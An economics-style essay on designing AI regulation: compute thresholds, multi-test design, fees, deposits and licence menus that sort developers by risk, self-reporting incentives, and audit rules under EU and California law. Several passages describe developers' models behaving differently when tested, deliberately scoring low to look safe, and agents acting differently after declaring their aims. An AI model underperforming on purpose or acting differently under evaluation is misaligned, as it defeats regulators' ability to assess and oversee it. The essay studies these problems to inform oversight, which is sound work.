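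If faking takes no effort or money, the regulator learns nothing from a test of this kind, wherever the pass mark is. This is a serious problem for capability tests that developers run themselves, which are easy to manipulate. Perez-Richet and Skreta's main example is the software that some carmakers used to detect an emissions test and run the engine more cleanly while it lasted. They show that when faking takes no effort or money, only technology that detects it can make the test useful. An AI regulator might look for signs that a model behaves differently under test and discount its results accordingly.

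A higher pass mark also works well only if faking costs all developers about the same. Suppose one developer can fake for $0.5 million a point and another can't fake at all. With a pass mark of 80, the first passes with a true score of 40, while the second fails with 75.

Regulators usually need more than one test, since a model that is useless for making pathogens may be excellent at hacking. Qiu and Shan (2025), in *Multi-dimensional Test Design*, consider a regulator that must never approve an unqualified applicant and wants to approve as many qualified ones as it can. The best design depends on whether applicants fake their qualities or really improve them. If they fake, the regulator should set the passing mark for each test above its true standard and give the tests one after another in a fixed order. The stricter tests keep out unqualified applicants but also some qualified ones, and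 the predictable order makes it easier for qualified applicants to pass. If applicants really improve, the regulator should test for its true standards all at once, because anyone who meets every standard at the same time is qualified.

Qiu and Shan illustrate the difference with banks, which could buy liquid assets before a liquidity test and sell them before a leverage test. Similarly, a developer could submit a version of its model tuned to refuse biology questions, and later another tuned to refuse hacking requests. Testing one frozen version on both kinds of request would stop this. It would also suit developers that permanently remove dangerous abilities, though not those that only hide them from both tests.

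### Graded duties or a single threshold

A single threshold is an extreme way of weighting a proxy. It gives no weight to differences in compute between developers on the same side of the threshold, and a very large weight to even a tiny difference between developers on opposite sides.

Suppose duties cost $20 million above 10^26 FLOP and nothing below. A developer at 1.1 × 10^26 that can keep a tenth of its compute out of the count saves the full $20 million. If duties instead rose by $10 million for each tenfold increase in compute, from nothing at 10^25 to $20 million at 10^27, doing so would save about $460,000. If the manipulation costs $1 million in engineering and legal fees, the developer will use it only under the single threshold.

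However, grading gives more developers a reason to lower their counts. A developer at 5 × 10^26 gains nothing from trimming its count by a tenth under the threshold rule, but under the graded schedule it would also save $460,000. If trimming is cheap enough, every developer will do it. Frankel and Kartik do not settle which design is better, because they compare only rules in which the decision changes linearly with the proxy, and Ball shows that nonlinear rules can sometimes do better. Grading looks most attractive where developers can make small adjustments but only at some fixed cost. It also requires duties that can vary by degree, such as the length of an inspection or the number of outside testers, so it doesn't suit duties such as filing an incident report.

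### Secret and random criteria

Ball proves that hiding the weights from developers by drawing them at random doesn't help the regulator in his model, though it might if developers disliked risk. In the example with one proxy, suppose the regulator announces that it will draw a weight of either 0.39 or 0.79, with equal chances. Developers care about the average, 0.59, so they game exactly as much as before, but the lottery adds noise and the error rises from 0.289 to 0.343. Random approval did help with the pass mark, because it removed the sudden reward for reaching a particular score.

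According to Ball, keeping the criteria secret may improve accuracy if it lowers everyone's return from gaming equally, but may reduce it if people form different beliefs about the rule. Reduced accuracy seems likely for AI, because large laboratories, unlike start-ups, can hire former officials who know what the agency looks for. Secrecy also defeats the purpose of committing to a low weight. Developers who can't see the weight will assume that the regulator is using whatever fits its data best, and they will game the proxy accordingly.

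The more basic objection to a secret threshold is legal. A company can't obey a rule if it can't find out whether the rule applies to it, and a court can't easily check whether officials applied the threshold fairly. This objection is much weaker when regulators keep only test questions or inspection dates secret. A developer doesn't need to know which pathogens the examiners will ask about to know that it must not release a model that helps make them. There is also a good reason to keep such details secret. *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response* (2026) models an auditor that commits in advance to how closely it will look at each kind of failure. The developer then concentrates its fixes where the auditor looks hardest, so the remaining harm collects where it is least visible.

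Regulators face pressure to disclose confidential test details when a lot of money depends on them. The Federal Reserve's stress tests estimate how large banks would fare in a severe recession, and the results help set how much capital each bank must hold. Banking groups sued in December 2024 for more transparency and a larger say in the rules, according to Bao Yilong's Chinese news report *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*. In September 2026, the Fed's board voted 6–1 to seek comments on its scenarios and models every year and to average results over two years, according to *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026).

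The dissenter, Michael Barr, warned that the changes would significantly weaken the tests. Christopher Appel, a former Fed official, would rather stop using the tests to set capital requirements and keep them as a flexible way of finding weaknesses. AI regulators face the same choice. A test will be hard to keep confidential if it automatically triggers expensive duties, but may be easier to protect if inspectors only use it to decide where to look.

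### Whether regulators can commit

A regulator that commits to a weight of 0.59 on compute will soon see data that a weight of 0.74 fits best. Its analysts will correctly report that the rule gives compute too little weight. If the agency follows their advice, developers will game the proxy more, and the error will rise from 0.29 to 0.37. The agency will find the advice hard to resist, especially after an accident at a developer whose high compute the rule had partly discounted.

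A weight written into a statute is harder to change than one an agency sets, so legislation provides some commitment, but it also keeps weights in force after technology has made them obsolete. Pass–fail tests require less commitment. Perez-Richet and Skreta show that a regulator that can commit to the design of a test gains nothing by also committing to how it will act on the result, because an official who sees only "approve" or "reject" can do no better than follow the recommendation.

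*Dynamic Test Design* (Cetemen and Dilmé, 2026) models a regulator or employer that keeps someone on probation and chooses at each moment how intensely to test them. If the tests are too revealing, a bad type imitates a good one and the tests reveal nothing, which limits how much the tester can learn at a time. Tests usually become less intense as probation goes on if the tester cannot commit to future tests in advance. A tester that can commit keeps them equally intense throughout, even when it is nearly certain of the person's type. For AI, such a commitment would mean examining a laboratory as closely after five clean audits as after the first, which an agency with a small budget will find difficult to justify.

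Commitment is also harder when several governments regulate the same companies. Frankel and Kartik note that a bank with many competitors can't afford to underuse credit data, because it would lose money on worse lending decisions and barely change how borrowers behave. A single American state is in a similar position. If it alone gave compute less weight, its duties would fit developers less well, and developers would keep gaming the proxy because of other governments' rules. New York and Illinois have largely avoided this problem by adopting California's thresholds, so developers face nearly a single rule, but any of the three states could depart from the shared thresholds.

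## Offering options that sort developers by risk

A regulator can also let developers choose between sets of duties and learn about their risk from their choices. Car insurers do this by offering a cheap policy with a large deductible and an expensive one with a small deductible. Careful drivers tend to pick the first. The regulator can use this method without observing danger, but it needs an option that safe developers find worth taking and dangerous ones do not. Such options are hard to find for AI.

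### A menu for two developers

In 1982 David Baron and Roger Myerson extended the reasoning behind Mirrlees's income tax to a monopolist whose regulator doesn't know its costs. In their model, the regulator sets an output, a price and a payment for each level of cost the firm might have, and the firm chooses the combination it likes best (Amador and Bagwell, 2021, *Regulating a Monopolist With Uncertain Costs Without Transfers*).

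Suppose a government pays two developers, Alder and Birch, to do safety work but can't tell which has the lower costs. A unit of work costs $2 million at Alder and $4 million at Birch, which has more to fix. The public values x units at either firm at 12x − x²/2, in millions of dollars, and counts every dollar it pays as a cost. If the government knew which firm was which, it would buy 10 units from Alder for $20 million and 8 units from Birch for $32 million. If it offers both deals to both firms, Alder will take the one meant for Birch, because it can do 8 units for $16 million and keep the other $16 million.

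Let x be the units of work in an option and t the payment. The menu has to satisfy two *participation constraints*, so that each firm covers its costs:

tA − 2xA ≥ 0 and tB − 4xB ≥ 0.

It also has to satisfy two *incentive constraints*, so that neither firm prefers the other's option:

tA − 2xA ≥ tB − 2xB and tB − 4xB ≥ tA − 4xA.

Birch's payment can be just enough to cover its costs of 4xB. Alder could take that option and keep 2xB, so its own option has to leave it at least that much. This 2xB is Alder's information rent, and it grows with the amount of work in Birch's option. The government therefore buys less from Birch than it would if it owed no rent. Cutting Birch's option from 8 units to 6 reduces the net value of Birch's work by $2 million but saves $4 million in rent.

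| Option | Units of work | Payment | Alder's profit | Birch's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meant for Alder | 10 | $32 million | $12 million | −$8 million |
| Meant for Birch | 6 | $24 million | $12 million | 0 |

Baron and Myerson's monopolist follows the same pattern. If the regulator cares more about consumers than about profits, a firm with the lowest possible cost charges a price equal to its cost, while every other firm charges more than its cost and sells less than is ideal.

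An extra unit of work always costs Birch more than Alder, a property economists call *single crossing*. Adding the two incentive constraints gives 2(xA − xB) ≥ 0, so under any workable menu Alder does at least as much work as Birch. A safety regulator usually wants Birch to do more. Suppose work at Alder is worth only 4x − x²/2, so the government would like 2 units from Alder and 8 from Birch. It would have to pay Birch at least $24 million for the six extra units, but Alder would accept the same offer, because the units would cost it only $12 million. The best the government can do while keeping both firms is to buy 4 units from each.

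### When the regulator cannot pay

Safety regulators normally impose duties without paying developers to carry them out. If a menu offers only heavier and lighter duties, every developer will therefore pick the lightest, and the menu won't sort them by risk.

Amador and Bagwell found that if a regulator can neither pay nor tax Baron and Myerson's monopolist, the best policy under fairly general conditions is a single price cap. Firms with low costs may choose a price below the cap, firms with higher costs all charge the cap, and firms whose costs are higher still may have to close. Suppose a firm sells 10 − p units at price p and has a fixed cost of 5 and a unit cost between 2 and 4. The lowest cap that lets every such firm break even is 5. At that price each firm sells 5 units, so one with a unit cost of 4 earns no profit and one with a unit cost of 2 earns 10. If the regulator could pay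 or tax the firm, it could recover some of that 10 or obtain a lower price.

A uniform safety standard resembles the price cap in that developers that can meet it cheaply keep the benefit of their low costs, and some that can't meet it leave the market. Amador and Bagwell treat a firm's closure as a loss to customers, but a safety regulator may welcome it if Birch is the one that leaves.

### Charging developers to prove that they are safe

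Even poor evidence about developers can help a regulator sort them by risk. Suppose full duties cost $6 million for every developer above a compute threshold. A developer may pay a fee to take a test, and it is exempt from the duties if it passes. Safe developers pass with probability 0.95 and dangerous ones with probability 0.2. Before the fee, taking the test saves a safe developer 0.95 × $6 million = $5.7 million on average and a dangerous one 0.2 × $6 million = $1.2 million. If the fee is between these two amounts, only safe developers apply, so no dangerous developer is exempted even though one in five would pass the test.

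Safe developers do best if the fee is just above the lower limit. With a fee of $1.3 million, their expected cost is $1.6 million, which accounts for a 5 percent chance of failing and bearing the full duties. With a fee of $5.6 million, their expected cost is $5.9 million, so they gain almost nothing by applying. But a fee near the lower limit leaves little room for error. If dangerous developers actually have a 30 percent chance of passing, the limit is $1.8 million, and they would all apply at a fee of $1.3 million. A fee of $2.5 million would deter them unless their chance of passing exceeded about 42 percent.

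The limits depend on the terms of the test.

| Terms | Deters dangerous developers if above | Safe developers apply if below |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt per fee | $1.2 million | $5.7 million |
| Three attempts per fee | $2.9 million | $6.0 million |
| Ten attempts per fee | $5.4 million | $6.0 million |
| One attempt; duties cost dangerous developers $15 million | $3.0 million | $5.7 million |
| Deposit that a developer loses only if it fails | $1.5 million | $114 million |

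With three independent attempts, a dangerous developer passes at least once with probability 1 − 0.8³ = 0.488, which raises the lower limit on the fee to about $2.9 million. Charging for each attempt brings the limit back to $1.2 million, because a dangerous developer expects to lose money on each attempt at any fee above that. Private rehearsal is harder to prevent. A developer that obtains the questions can adjust its model until it passes and pay the fee only when it is sure of success, so no fee below $6 million would deter it.

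Dangerous developers may also have more to gain from an exemption. If duties cost them more than $28.5 million, a one-in-five chance of passing is worth more to them than a near-certain pass is to a safe developer, and no fee will deter them without also deterring safe developers.

A deposit works much better than a fee because safe developers rarely lose it. With a deposit of $2 million, a dangerous developer expects to save $1.2 million in duties but lose $1.6 million, so it doesn't choose this option. A safe developer loses only $100,000 on average. However, a start-up can't forfeit money it doesn't have. The economists Danau and Vinella analyse contracts in which payments depend on a noisy signal of the firm's type and the firm can lose only a limited amount. Under some conditions, the contract works as well as if the type were known. When those conditions fail, the firm's output has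 to depart from the ideal level, though in some cases the firm still earns no information rent.

All these schemes sort developers by what they believe about their models. If Birch sincerely thinks its model is harmless, it will pay the fee and take the test, with a one-in-five chance of an exemption. Developers can sincerely misjudge their models because they often discover what a model can do only after training it.

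### Europe's procedure for contesting the presumption

A developer that uses the EU's procedure to argue that a model above 10^25 FLOP poses no systemic risk must supply the evidence. In its guidelines, the European Commission asks for test results, or forecasts of them if the model is unfinished. It also strongly advises developers to describe anything else that affects capability, such as the model's architecture, its training data and methods, and the tools it will use. Officials then decide whether the arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question, taking into account how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold. A developer facing rejection receives a draft of the decision and may respond to it.

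Safeguards do not count as evidence because, in the Commission's view, a model with safeguards still poses systemic risks, which its developer must keep assessing and reducing. Alder could probably cite its removal of virology papers and attack code from the training data, because the choice of data affects what the model can do. It probably could not rely on running the model only on its own servers.

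The main question is usually whether the model's capabilities at least match those of the most advanced models, a standard that is expected to rise over time under the guidelines. If leading models now use about 10^27 FLOP, as Sacks claims, a developer with a model at 2 × 10^25 FLOP has a much better argument than it would have had when leading models were close to the threshold. But a model does not become safer when others overtake it, and Birch's model might do poorly on general tests and still be excellent at finding software flaws.

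Birch might even avoid the procedure. The guidelines give examples of models that fall outside the rules for general-purpose AI despite using 10^24 FLOP, because they can only transcribe speech, play chess or model the weather. A model that could only attack software might fall outside the rules for the same reason. The Commission could not designate it either, because its power to designate covers only general-purpose models.

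A failed application costs a developer very little. The developer remains bound by the duties while the Commission decides, so if it loses, it has wasted only the money spent preparing its arguments. It would need much of the same evidence for its compulsory risk assessment anyway. If the extra work costs $100,000 and the duties cost $6 million, applying is worthwhile for any developer with more than a 1.7 percent chance of success. The cost of applying corresponds to the fee in the fee example, and it is far too low to deter dangerous developers, so the outcome depends on how well officials judge the evidence.

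The procedure seems to give a developer one attempt per model, because the European Commission's text of Article 52 provides for arguments only with the notification and reserves later reassessments for models that the Commission has designated itself. A developer whose arguments succeed must still notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially or if its information turns out to be seriously incomplete or misleading. Since 2 August 2026, officials have also been able to restrict access to the market and to evaluate models themselves instead of relying on the developer's tests, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

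Delay reduces the value of an exemption for safe developers too, because an exemption is not retroactive, according to the European Commission's published answers. Article 52 sets no deadline for the decision. If officials took four months to decide on a model that stays on sale for a year, a safe developer could save only about two-thirds of the cost of the duties.

No developer is publicly known to have tried the procedure by early December 2026, though one may have done so confidentially. The leading laboratories could hardly deny that their models are among the most advanced. The European Commission also reports that most of the relevant developers have signed its code of practice and are implementing it, so they have already done much of the work that an exemption would spare them. An exemption would still let them avoid some scrutiny. According to Mätzler, when the AI Office sent its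 first requests for information in August, developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties.

### Why silence reveals little

A regulator might hope to learn something from a developer's failure to offer evidence, as buyers do from a seller's silence in some ordinary markets. Suppose three sellers have laptops whose batteries last 4, 8 and 12 hours, each seller can publish a reliable test result, and buyers pay according to the battery life they expect. The seller of the 12-hour laptop publishes its result. Buyers then expect the other two to last 6 hours on average, so the seller of the 8-hour laptop publishes too. Only the seller of the 4-hour laptop stays silent, and buyers can infer from this that its laptop has the shortest battery life.

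The reasoning depends on sellers being unable to fake a good test result. A seller can withhold one but can't make a 4-hour battery last 12 hours. A weak model can't fake a high score either, but developers facing safety duties want their models to look weak, and a strong model can deliberately score low. Birch could therefore match any low score Alder publishes, so neither a low score nor silence distinguishes them.

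Bertuzzi (2026) reported in March that an official at the EU's AI Office had found some smaller developers forthcoming and larger ones hesitant, even about a compulsory summary of their training data. This reluctance is weak evidence about risk, because the larger companies may have more dangerous capabilities to hide but also have more trade secrets to protect.

Economists usually use the *revelation principle* to study what people can be induced to reveal. The principle is that if some scheme leads every type to the outcome the designer wants, the designer can reach the same outcomes by asking each participant for its type and making honesty its best answer. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2007), in its scientific background to that year's economics prize, credits Allan Gibbard with the first version in 1973 and explains that the principle made otherwise intractable design problems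 solvable. Its usual form assumes that any type can claim to be any other.

Green and Laffont (1986), in *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*, let the claims a participant can make depend on its true type, rather than assuming that any type can imitate any other. They showed that the revelation principle still holds when imitation is transitive. This means that if a strong model can pass as a middling one, and a middling one can pass as weak, then the strong model must also be able to pass as weak.

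When the condition fails, a regulator can gain by accepting some dishonesty. Suppose examiners notice a large drop in performance but not a small one. A strong model can then pass as middling and a middling one as weak, but a strong model can't pass as weak. The regulator wants to exempt both middling and weak models. If it exempts every model that appears middling or weak, strong models will qualify too. If it exempts only models that appear weak, developers of middling models will lower their performance slightly to qualify, but strong models still can't qualify. The regulator then exempts only the models it wanted to, even though every developer of a middling model misrepresents it. Perez-Richet and Skreta's raised pass mark works in a similar way.

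If a strong model can imitate any weaker one, as happens when examiners can't detect deliberate failure, Green and Laffont's condition holds, but the result is discouraging. The regulator can consider only schemes that give developers no reason to lie, and the developer of a strong model has no reason to lie only if weaker models get no lighter treatment. Test scores alone then can't justify an exemption. Nirvikar Singh and Wittman (2001) argue that the condition may be too restrictive in practice, and they show that partial verification can achieve more when the designer can also make compensating payments, which safety regulators rarely can.

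The fee example depends on a dangerous developer having only a 0.2 chance of passing. If its model could deliberately fail hacking tests, it would look like a safe model and pass with probability 0.95. The lower limit on the fee would then rise to $5.7 million, the same as the upper limit, and no fee would separate dangerous developers from safe ones. To get the probability back to 0.2, examiners would have to catch about 79 percent of the dangerous models that hide their abilities. They have a better chance if they can retrain the model on the dangerous task and see how quickly it improves, or check training records that the developer made for other purposes.

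### Licences and the problem with checklists

Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, asked which safety or fairness requirements a licensing scheme can enforce when evidence is noisy. In their model, a provider pays an entry fee C and picks a licence from a menu. Each licence sets how much the provider may earn, up to a cap R, for each result its model could get in the regulator's tests. A model's *evidence distribution* is the probability of each possible test result, and a requirement classes every such distribution as compliant or non-compliant. The scheme enforces the requirement if every compliant provider can expect to earn more than C under at least one licence, and every non-compliant provider can expect to earn less than C under all of them.

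Singh and colleagues proved that a successful menu exists if and only if the set of non-compliant distributions is closed and convex. *Convex* means that any random mixture of two non-compliant distributions is also non-compliant, and *closed* means that the set includes its own boundary. Statisticians call such a set a *credal set*.

The scheme with a fee and a test satisfies this condition. In this scheme, a model's evidence distribution is its chance of passing, the fee corresponds to C, and the $6 million saving corresponds to R. With a fee of $2 million, applying saves a developer money on average only if its model has more than a one-third chance of passing. The models whose developers don't apply have chances between zero and one-third, and any mixture of two such chances is also in that range.

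The test also has to be accurate enough to keep the pass rate of non-compliant providers at or below C/R, because above that rate they would apply. If passing were worth $1 billion and the fee stayed at $2 million, a non-compliant provider would apply with any chance of passing above 0.2 percent. A test that works well for granting an exemption from paperwork could therefore be useless for deciding whether a valuable product may go on sale.

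A checklist usually fails the condition. Suppose a model complies if it gives dangerous answers to at most 10 percent of hacking questions and at most 10 percent of biology questions. A provider has two models, G and H, and can send each question to one of them at random.

| Model | Dangerous hacking answers | Dangerous biology answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | 16% | 2% | Fails on hacking |
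| H | 2% | 16% | Fails on biology |
| Half of the questions to each | 9% | 9% | Passes both |

The provider has passed by combining two failing models, but the combination is no safer overall, since the two percentages still add up to 18. No menu of licences can handle all three cases correctly. A provider's expected earnings from a licence are an average over possible test results, so the mixture's expected earnings are exactly halfway between those of G and H. If G and H both lose money on average, so does the mixture, even though it complies.

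To bar every mixture of failing models, the regulator would have to reject any model whose two percentages add up to more than 10. An ordinary model with 6 percent on each test would lose its licence, as would half of all combinations that satisfy the checklist. Singh and colleagues also suggest replacing separate requirements with a limit on a weighted average, which meets the condition. This makes sense if a little less risk in hacking can offset a little more in biology, but regulators may not accept that trade.

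The theorem is less discouraging when evidence is plentiful. It applies to licences that depend on a single draw of evidence, and it allows for every possible distribution. A regulator that asked every model 10,000 questions of each kind would learn both percentages almost exactly, so it could refuse G and H and license the mixture. The problem remains serious when evidence is scarce, for example when it is one long attempt by expert hackers to misuse a model.

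Singh and colleagues ran three experiments. In a simulation, a regulator prohibited three evidence distributions, and a provider mixed all three equally. The regulator granted the provider a licence when it compared the provider with each prohibited distribution separately, but prohibiting all mixtures as well made entry unprofitable for the provider.

Another experiment used Waterbirds, a set of photographs in which 95 percent of the waterbirds in the training data appear against water. A model trained in the standard way tends to judge by the background, which the regulator wanted to prevent. A second model was trained to rely less on the background. The entry fee was 15, and permitted earnings were capped at 250. The regulator used the first 300 photographs to set its baseline. After that, the second model's permitted earnings rose to the cap, while the standard model never earned back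 its fee. Nearly all the difference came from hard cases, such as waterbirds on land, so a safety regulator would learn most by concentrating on cases where dangerous and safe models are likely to behave differently.

The last experiment simulated a limit of 0.6 on the gap between two groups' rates of positive predictions. Providers in effect bet on their own fairness, and were allowed to earn more if the results supported them. The statistic overstated the gap, so some providers close to the limit had reason to stay out. Providers began to take part only when their gap was down to about 0.45.

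None of the experiments involved dangerous capabilities or real companies deciding whether to enter a market. The theoretical model also assumes that providers know their own evidence distributions and can mix AI models but can't make one behave differently when tested. If a dangerous model can reproduce a safe one's results, the two have the same evidence distribution, so no licence can attract the safe model's provider and deter the dangerous model's provider.

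### Restrictions that cost dangerous developers more

A regulator that can neither pay developers nor trust their tests may still be able to sort them by offering limits on use as an alternative to other duties. Suppose developers can either accept full duties costing $6 million or agree that their model will never run code or connect to other computers. The restriction costs Alder perhaps $500,000 in lost sales, because its customers want letters and translations. It costs Birch $30 million, because its model is mainly for finding and exploiting software flaws. Alder accepts the restriction and Birch accepts the duties, and neither has to prove anything. Extra safety work was a poor way to sort the two firms because it costs the dangerous firm more, and that is the firm the regulator wants to do more of it. A restriction on use also costs the dangerous firm more, but it can sort them because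 the regulator can exempt firms that accept it from other duties.

Two recent models of contracts for AI agents (systems that act on their own) use similar instruments. In *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), an insurer doesn't know which AI model a customer is running. It offers a menu of safe default behaviours, one for each model the customer might declare, instead of sorting customers by payments alone. In *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026), the designer of a scheme can directly control access to tools, computing resources and deployment.

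Both models also account for behavior after the choice. The insurer's customer can declare one AI model and run another, and an agent can report its aims truthfully and still act differently later. Birch could likewise accept the restriction and quietly leave code execution switched on for its best customers. The option works only if someone can check how the AI model is operated, which is feasible when it runs on the developer's own servers but not when its weights are published. A regulator would therefore have to limit this option to developers that keep their weights private.

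Shifting duties to a developer's business customers would be a worse option to offer. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a company that builds a general-purpose AI and specialists that adapt it for particular uses. Even with no hidden types in the model, a weak safety minimum that applies only to the specialists can make the final products less safe than no rule would. The general developer invests less in safety because it knows the specialists will have to make up the difference.

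## Making self-reports truthful

Regulators get most of their information from developers. Developers count their own training compute, run most of the tests on their models, and are often the only people who know that something has gone wrong. A developer will report damaging information only if it expects to lose more by hiding it.

### When honesty pays

Let s be the amount a developer saves by concealing a fact, F the penalty if regulators discover it, and p the probability that they do. Honest reporting pays if

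p × F ≥ s.

Suppose a developer has used 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP and would save $5 million by reporting a figure below 10^26. California's SB 53 caps civil penalties at $1 million per violation. If the false figure counts as one violation, the developer comes out $4 million ahead even if the state is certain to catch it. The European Commission can fine a model provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with $10 billion in turnover could be fined $300 million, so the expected fine would exceed the $5 million saving once the chance of detection rose above about 1.7 percent. Stan notes that refusing an information request is also enough to bring a fine.

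The table shows the chance of detection that would make honesty pay, treating a euro as a dollar.

| Maximum penalty | If concealment saves $5 million | If concealment saves $50 million |
|---|---|---|
| California, one violation: $1 million | Impossible | Impossible |
| California, ten violations: $10 million | 50% | Impossible |
| EU, turnover up to $500 million: $15 million | 33% | Impossible |
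| EU, turnover of $2 billion: $60 million | 8.3% | 83% |
| EU, turnover of $10 billion: $300 million | 1.7% | 17% |

The last column applies when an honest report would delay a valuable product, which may cost a developer far more than paperwork. The likely fine is also smaller than the maximum. If the Commission usually imposed a tenth of the maximum, even the largest developer in the table would have to face at least a 17 percent chance of detection before honesty became the better choice when lying would save it $5 million.

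Fines based on turnover do little to deter a company like Cedar, which has no sales. Its maximum European fine is €15 million. SB 53 allows civil penalties only against large developers, so California could not fine Cedar.

Reputation and liability can make up for a low cap. If customers leave and victims sue when a cover-up comes to light, F includes those losses. With a $1 million fine and a 10 percent chance of detection, those losses would have to exceed $49 million to outweigh a saving of $5 million, which is not much for a company with billions in sales. But honest reports can also damage a developer's reputation. Suppose reporting an incident costs a developer $5 million in extra duties and, if the report is public, another $20 million in lost business. If a detected cover-up costs $151 million, including the fine, concealment costs $15.1 million on average. The developer therefore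 reports the incident only if the report is confidential.

This is a good argument for confidential channels like the one California's *SB 53* creates for summaries of risk assessments, though customers and researchers learn less from them. Liability deters the worst harms least. A company worth $2 billion can't pay $10 billion in damages, so its owners lose no more from a disaster of that size than from a smaller one that bankrupts the company.

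### Lighter penalties for developers that come forward

Regulators can also encourage self-reporting by charging less to those who report. In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, Kaplow and Shavell (1994) worked out how much less. In their model, people gain different amounts from a harmful act, and officials examine each person with probability p and impose a penalty s on anyone they find to have committed it. A violator who reports the act pays r instead and is not examined. Violators report if r ≤ ps, and people commit the act only if their gain is at least the smaller of r and ps.

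Suppose violators face a 10 percent chance of a penalty of 100. If the regulator instead charges those who report themselves just under 10, they will report, and deterrence barely changes because a violation still costs about 10. A firm that would gain 15 from the violation still commits it, and one that would gain 8 still does not. If the charge were 3, violators would also report, but the firm that would gain 8 would now commit the violation too.

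Self-reporting reduces the number of firms officials have to examine. Suppose 300 of 1,000 firms commit the violation. Without self-reporting, officials examine a tenth of all firms, or 100. With it, the 300 violators report and officials examine a tenth of the other 700, or 70, for the same deterrence. Firms that dislike risk also benefit, because they pay 10 for certain instead of facing a one-in-ten chance of paying 100.

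If examiners miss 30 percent of the violations they look for, the charge must fall to just under 7. Kaplow and Shavell found that such mistakes make self-reporting more valuable, because officials need more examinations to deter violations and so save more when violators come forward. They also observed that actual discounts are often too small, even when punishment is far from certain.

A European developer might discover that it left out the compute used to generate some synthetic data, and that it should have notified the Commission six months earlier that its model had passed 10^25 FLOP. If a late notification brings the same penalty as none, and the chance of detection is 10 percent, the developer is far better off staying silent. It would report if the charge for late notification were less than a tenth of the penalty. Under California's $1 million cap, that charge would have to be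 below $100,000.

The discount has to shrink as evidence accumulates, or developers will wait. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that an employee tells a journalist about the missing notification. If the developer can still report after the story appears and pay 10, waiting costs it an average of 1, so it will never come forward first. Kaplow and Shavell recommend a large reduction for a person who confesses when the police have little evidence and a small one when they have a lot. A regulator could apply this by ending the discount once it has asked a developer about the subject.

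A developer that reports an incident may have broken no rule, but the report can still lead to legal fees, inspections or a delayed release. If the maximum fine for failing to report is $1 million and the chance of detection is 50 percent, the expected fine is at most $500,000, so a developer gains from reporting only if these consequences cost it less than that. A regulator that responds to each report with months of investigation may therefore receive very few reports.

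Incident reports can also reduce harm, as when a company reports a toxic spill early enough for others to contain it. A prompt report that a model has broken into another company's systems is valuable for the same reason. To encourage such reports, it may be worth keeping the consequences of reporting well below the expected penalty for silence, even though this slightly weakens deterrence.

### Whom to audit

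Because developers gain by understating their compute, auditors should concentrate on low reports. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, derived this rule for contracts between an investor and a firm whose profits only the firm can see. When audits are expensive, the best contract without random audits requires a fixed payment and no audit if the firm does well. If the firm reports a bad result and asks to pay less, an auditor checks. An ordinary bond works this way, with the audit taking place in bankruptcy.

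Townsend also showed that random audits can do better. Suppose 20 developers report compute below a threshold, an audit costs $500,000, and a false report saves the developer $5 million. Auditing all 20 costs $10 million. If the penalty for a false report is $50 million, a 10 percent chance of an audit is enough to deter it, so the regulator can audit two developers chosen at random for $1 million. Larger penalties would allow fewer audits, but they would also do more harm to a developer who was wrongly accused by an auditor.

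*Hierarchical Design and Enforcement of Income-Tax Policies* (Sanchez and Sobel, 1993) studies a tax agency that wants to collect as much as it can. If taxpayers care only about their average gain, the agency's best policy sorts reported incomes into at most three groups. The simplest version has a single cutoff. For example, the agency might audit enough reports below $100,000 to make lying unprofitable and never audit reports of $100,000 or more. Someone who earns $60,000 then reports honestly, while someone who earns $150,000 reports $100,000. The agency accepts this loss because preventing it would require many more audits.

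A safety regulator with one compute threshold can avoid that loss by setting the cutoff at the threshold. All developers above the threshold have the same duties, so they gain nothing by reporting a lower figure that is still above it. If duties instead rise with compute, the largest developers have a reason to report figures as low as the cutoff.

### Reports just below the threshold

Reports just below the threshold deserve extra attention because a small lie is easier to support than a large one. A developer that used 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP can report 0.95 × 10^26 by leaving out some late training. To report 0.5 × 10^26, it would have to hide more than half of its chip time. Suppose either lie saves the developer $5 million, but the large one requires $3 million of false records and the small one costs nothing to support. With a penalty of $50 million, deterring the small lie takes a 10 percent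 chance of an audit, while 4 percent is enough for the large one because it saves only $2 million after the cost of the records. The regulator still has to audit some reports far below the threshold, because otherwise a developer would pay for the false records and report a figure below the audited range.

In Europe, a natural range for closer checks is 7.7 × 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP, because with the Commission's 30 percent margin of error, a model reported in that range could actually be above the threshold. Audits in that range would also help to distinguish real cuts in compute from false reports.

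Publishing the audit rule may improve compliance. In *Audit Rule Disclosure and Tax Compliance*, Di Gregorio and Paradisi (2022) studied an Italian scheme for small firms and self-employed people. The tax authority's software used each business's other figures to estimate what its revenue should have been, and businesses that declared at least that much were exempt from audits under the scheme. Many declared exactly that amount. Using records from 2007 to 2010, they estimate that revealing the threshold raised declared revenue by an average of 6.3 to 7.7 percent compared with keeping it secret.

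From 2011, the government increased the protection for businesses above their thresholds and promised to scrutinize those below more closely. Businesses already above their thresholds tended to declare relatively less, and those below tended to declare relatively more. Average reported profits in the affected industries rose by 16.2 percent over six years. Businesses learned their thresholds only after the year had ended, so the clusters reflect changes in reporting rather than in real activity.

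In Spain, by contrast, closer monitoring above €6 million led firms to report less revenue. The Italian authorities put the higher audit risk below the threshold, so firms escaped it by declaring more. Most frontier AI laws resemble the Spanish design because they subject developers above the compute threshold to more scrutiny. A regulator could counter the incentive to underreport by announcing that it will check a fixed share of reports just below the threshold. The Italian evidence only partly supports this idea, since many of those firms were already hiding revenue and nobody knows how many AI developers understate their compute.

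Sanchez and Sobel also found that a government gives its tax agency a smaller budget than the agency would like, because the agency counts every extra dollar collected as a gain, while the government also cares about the taxpayer who loses it. This argument for a smaller budget is weaker in safety regulation, where an audit that uncovers a dangerous model prevents harm in addition to transferring money.

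### Audits that find nothing

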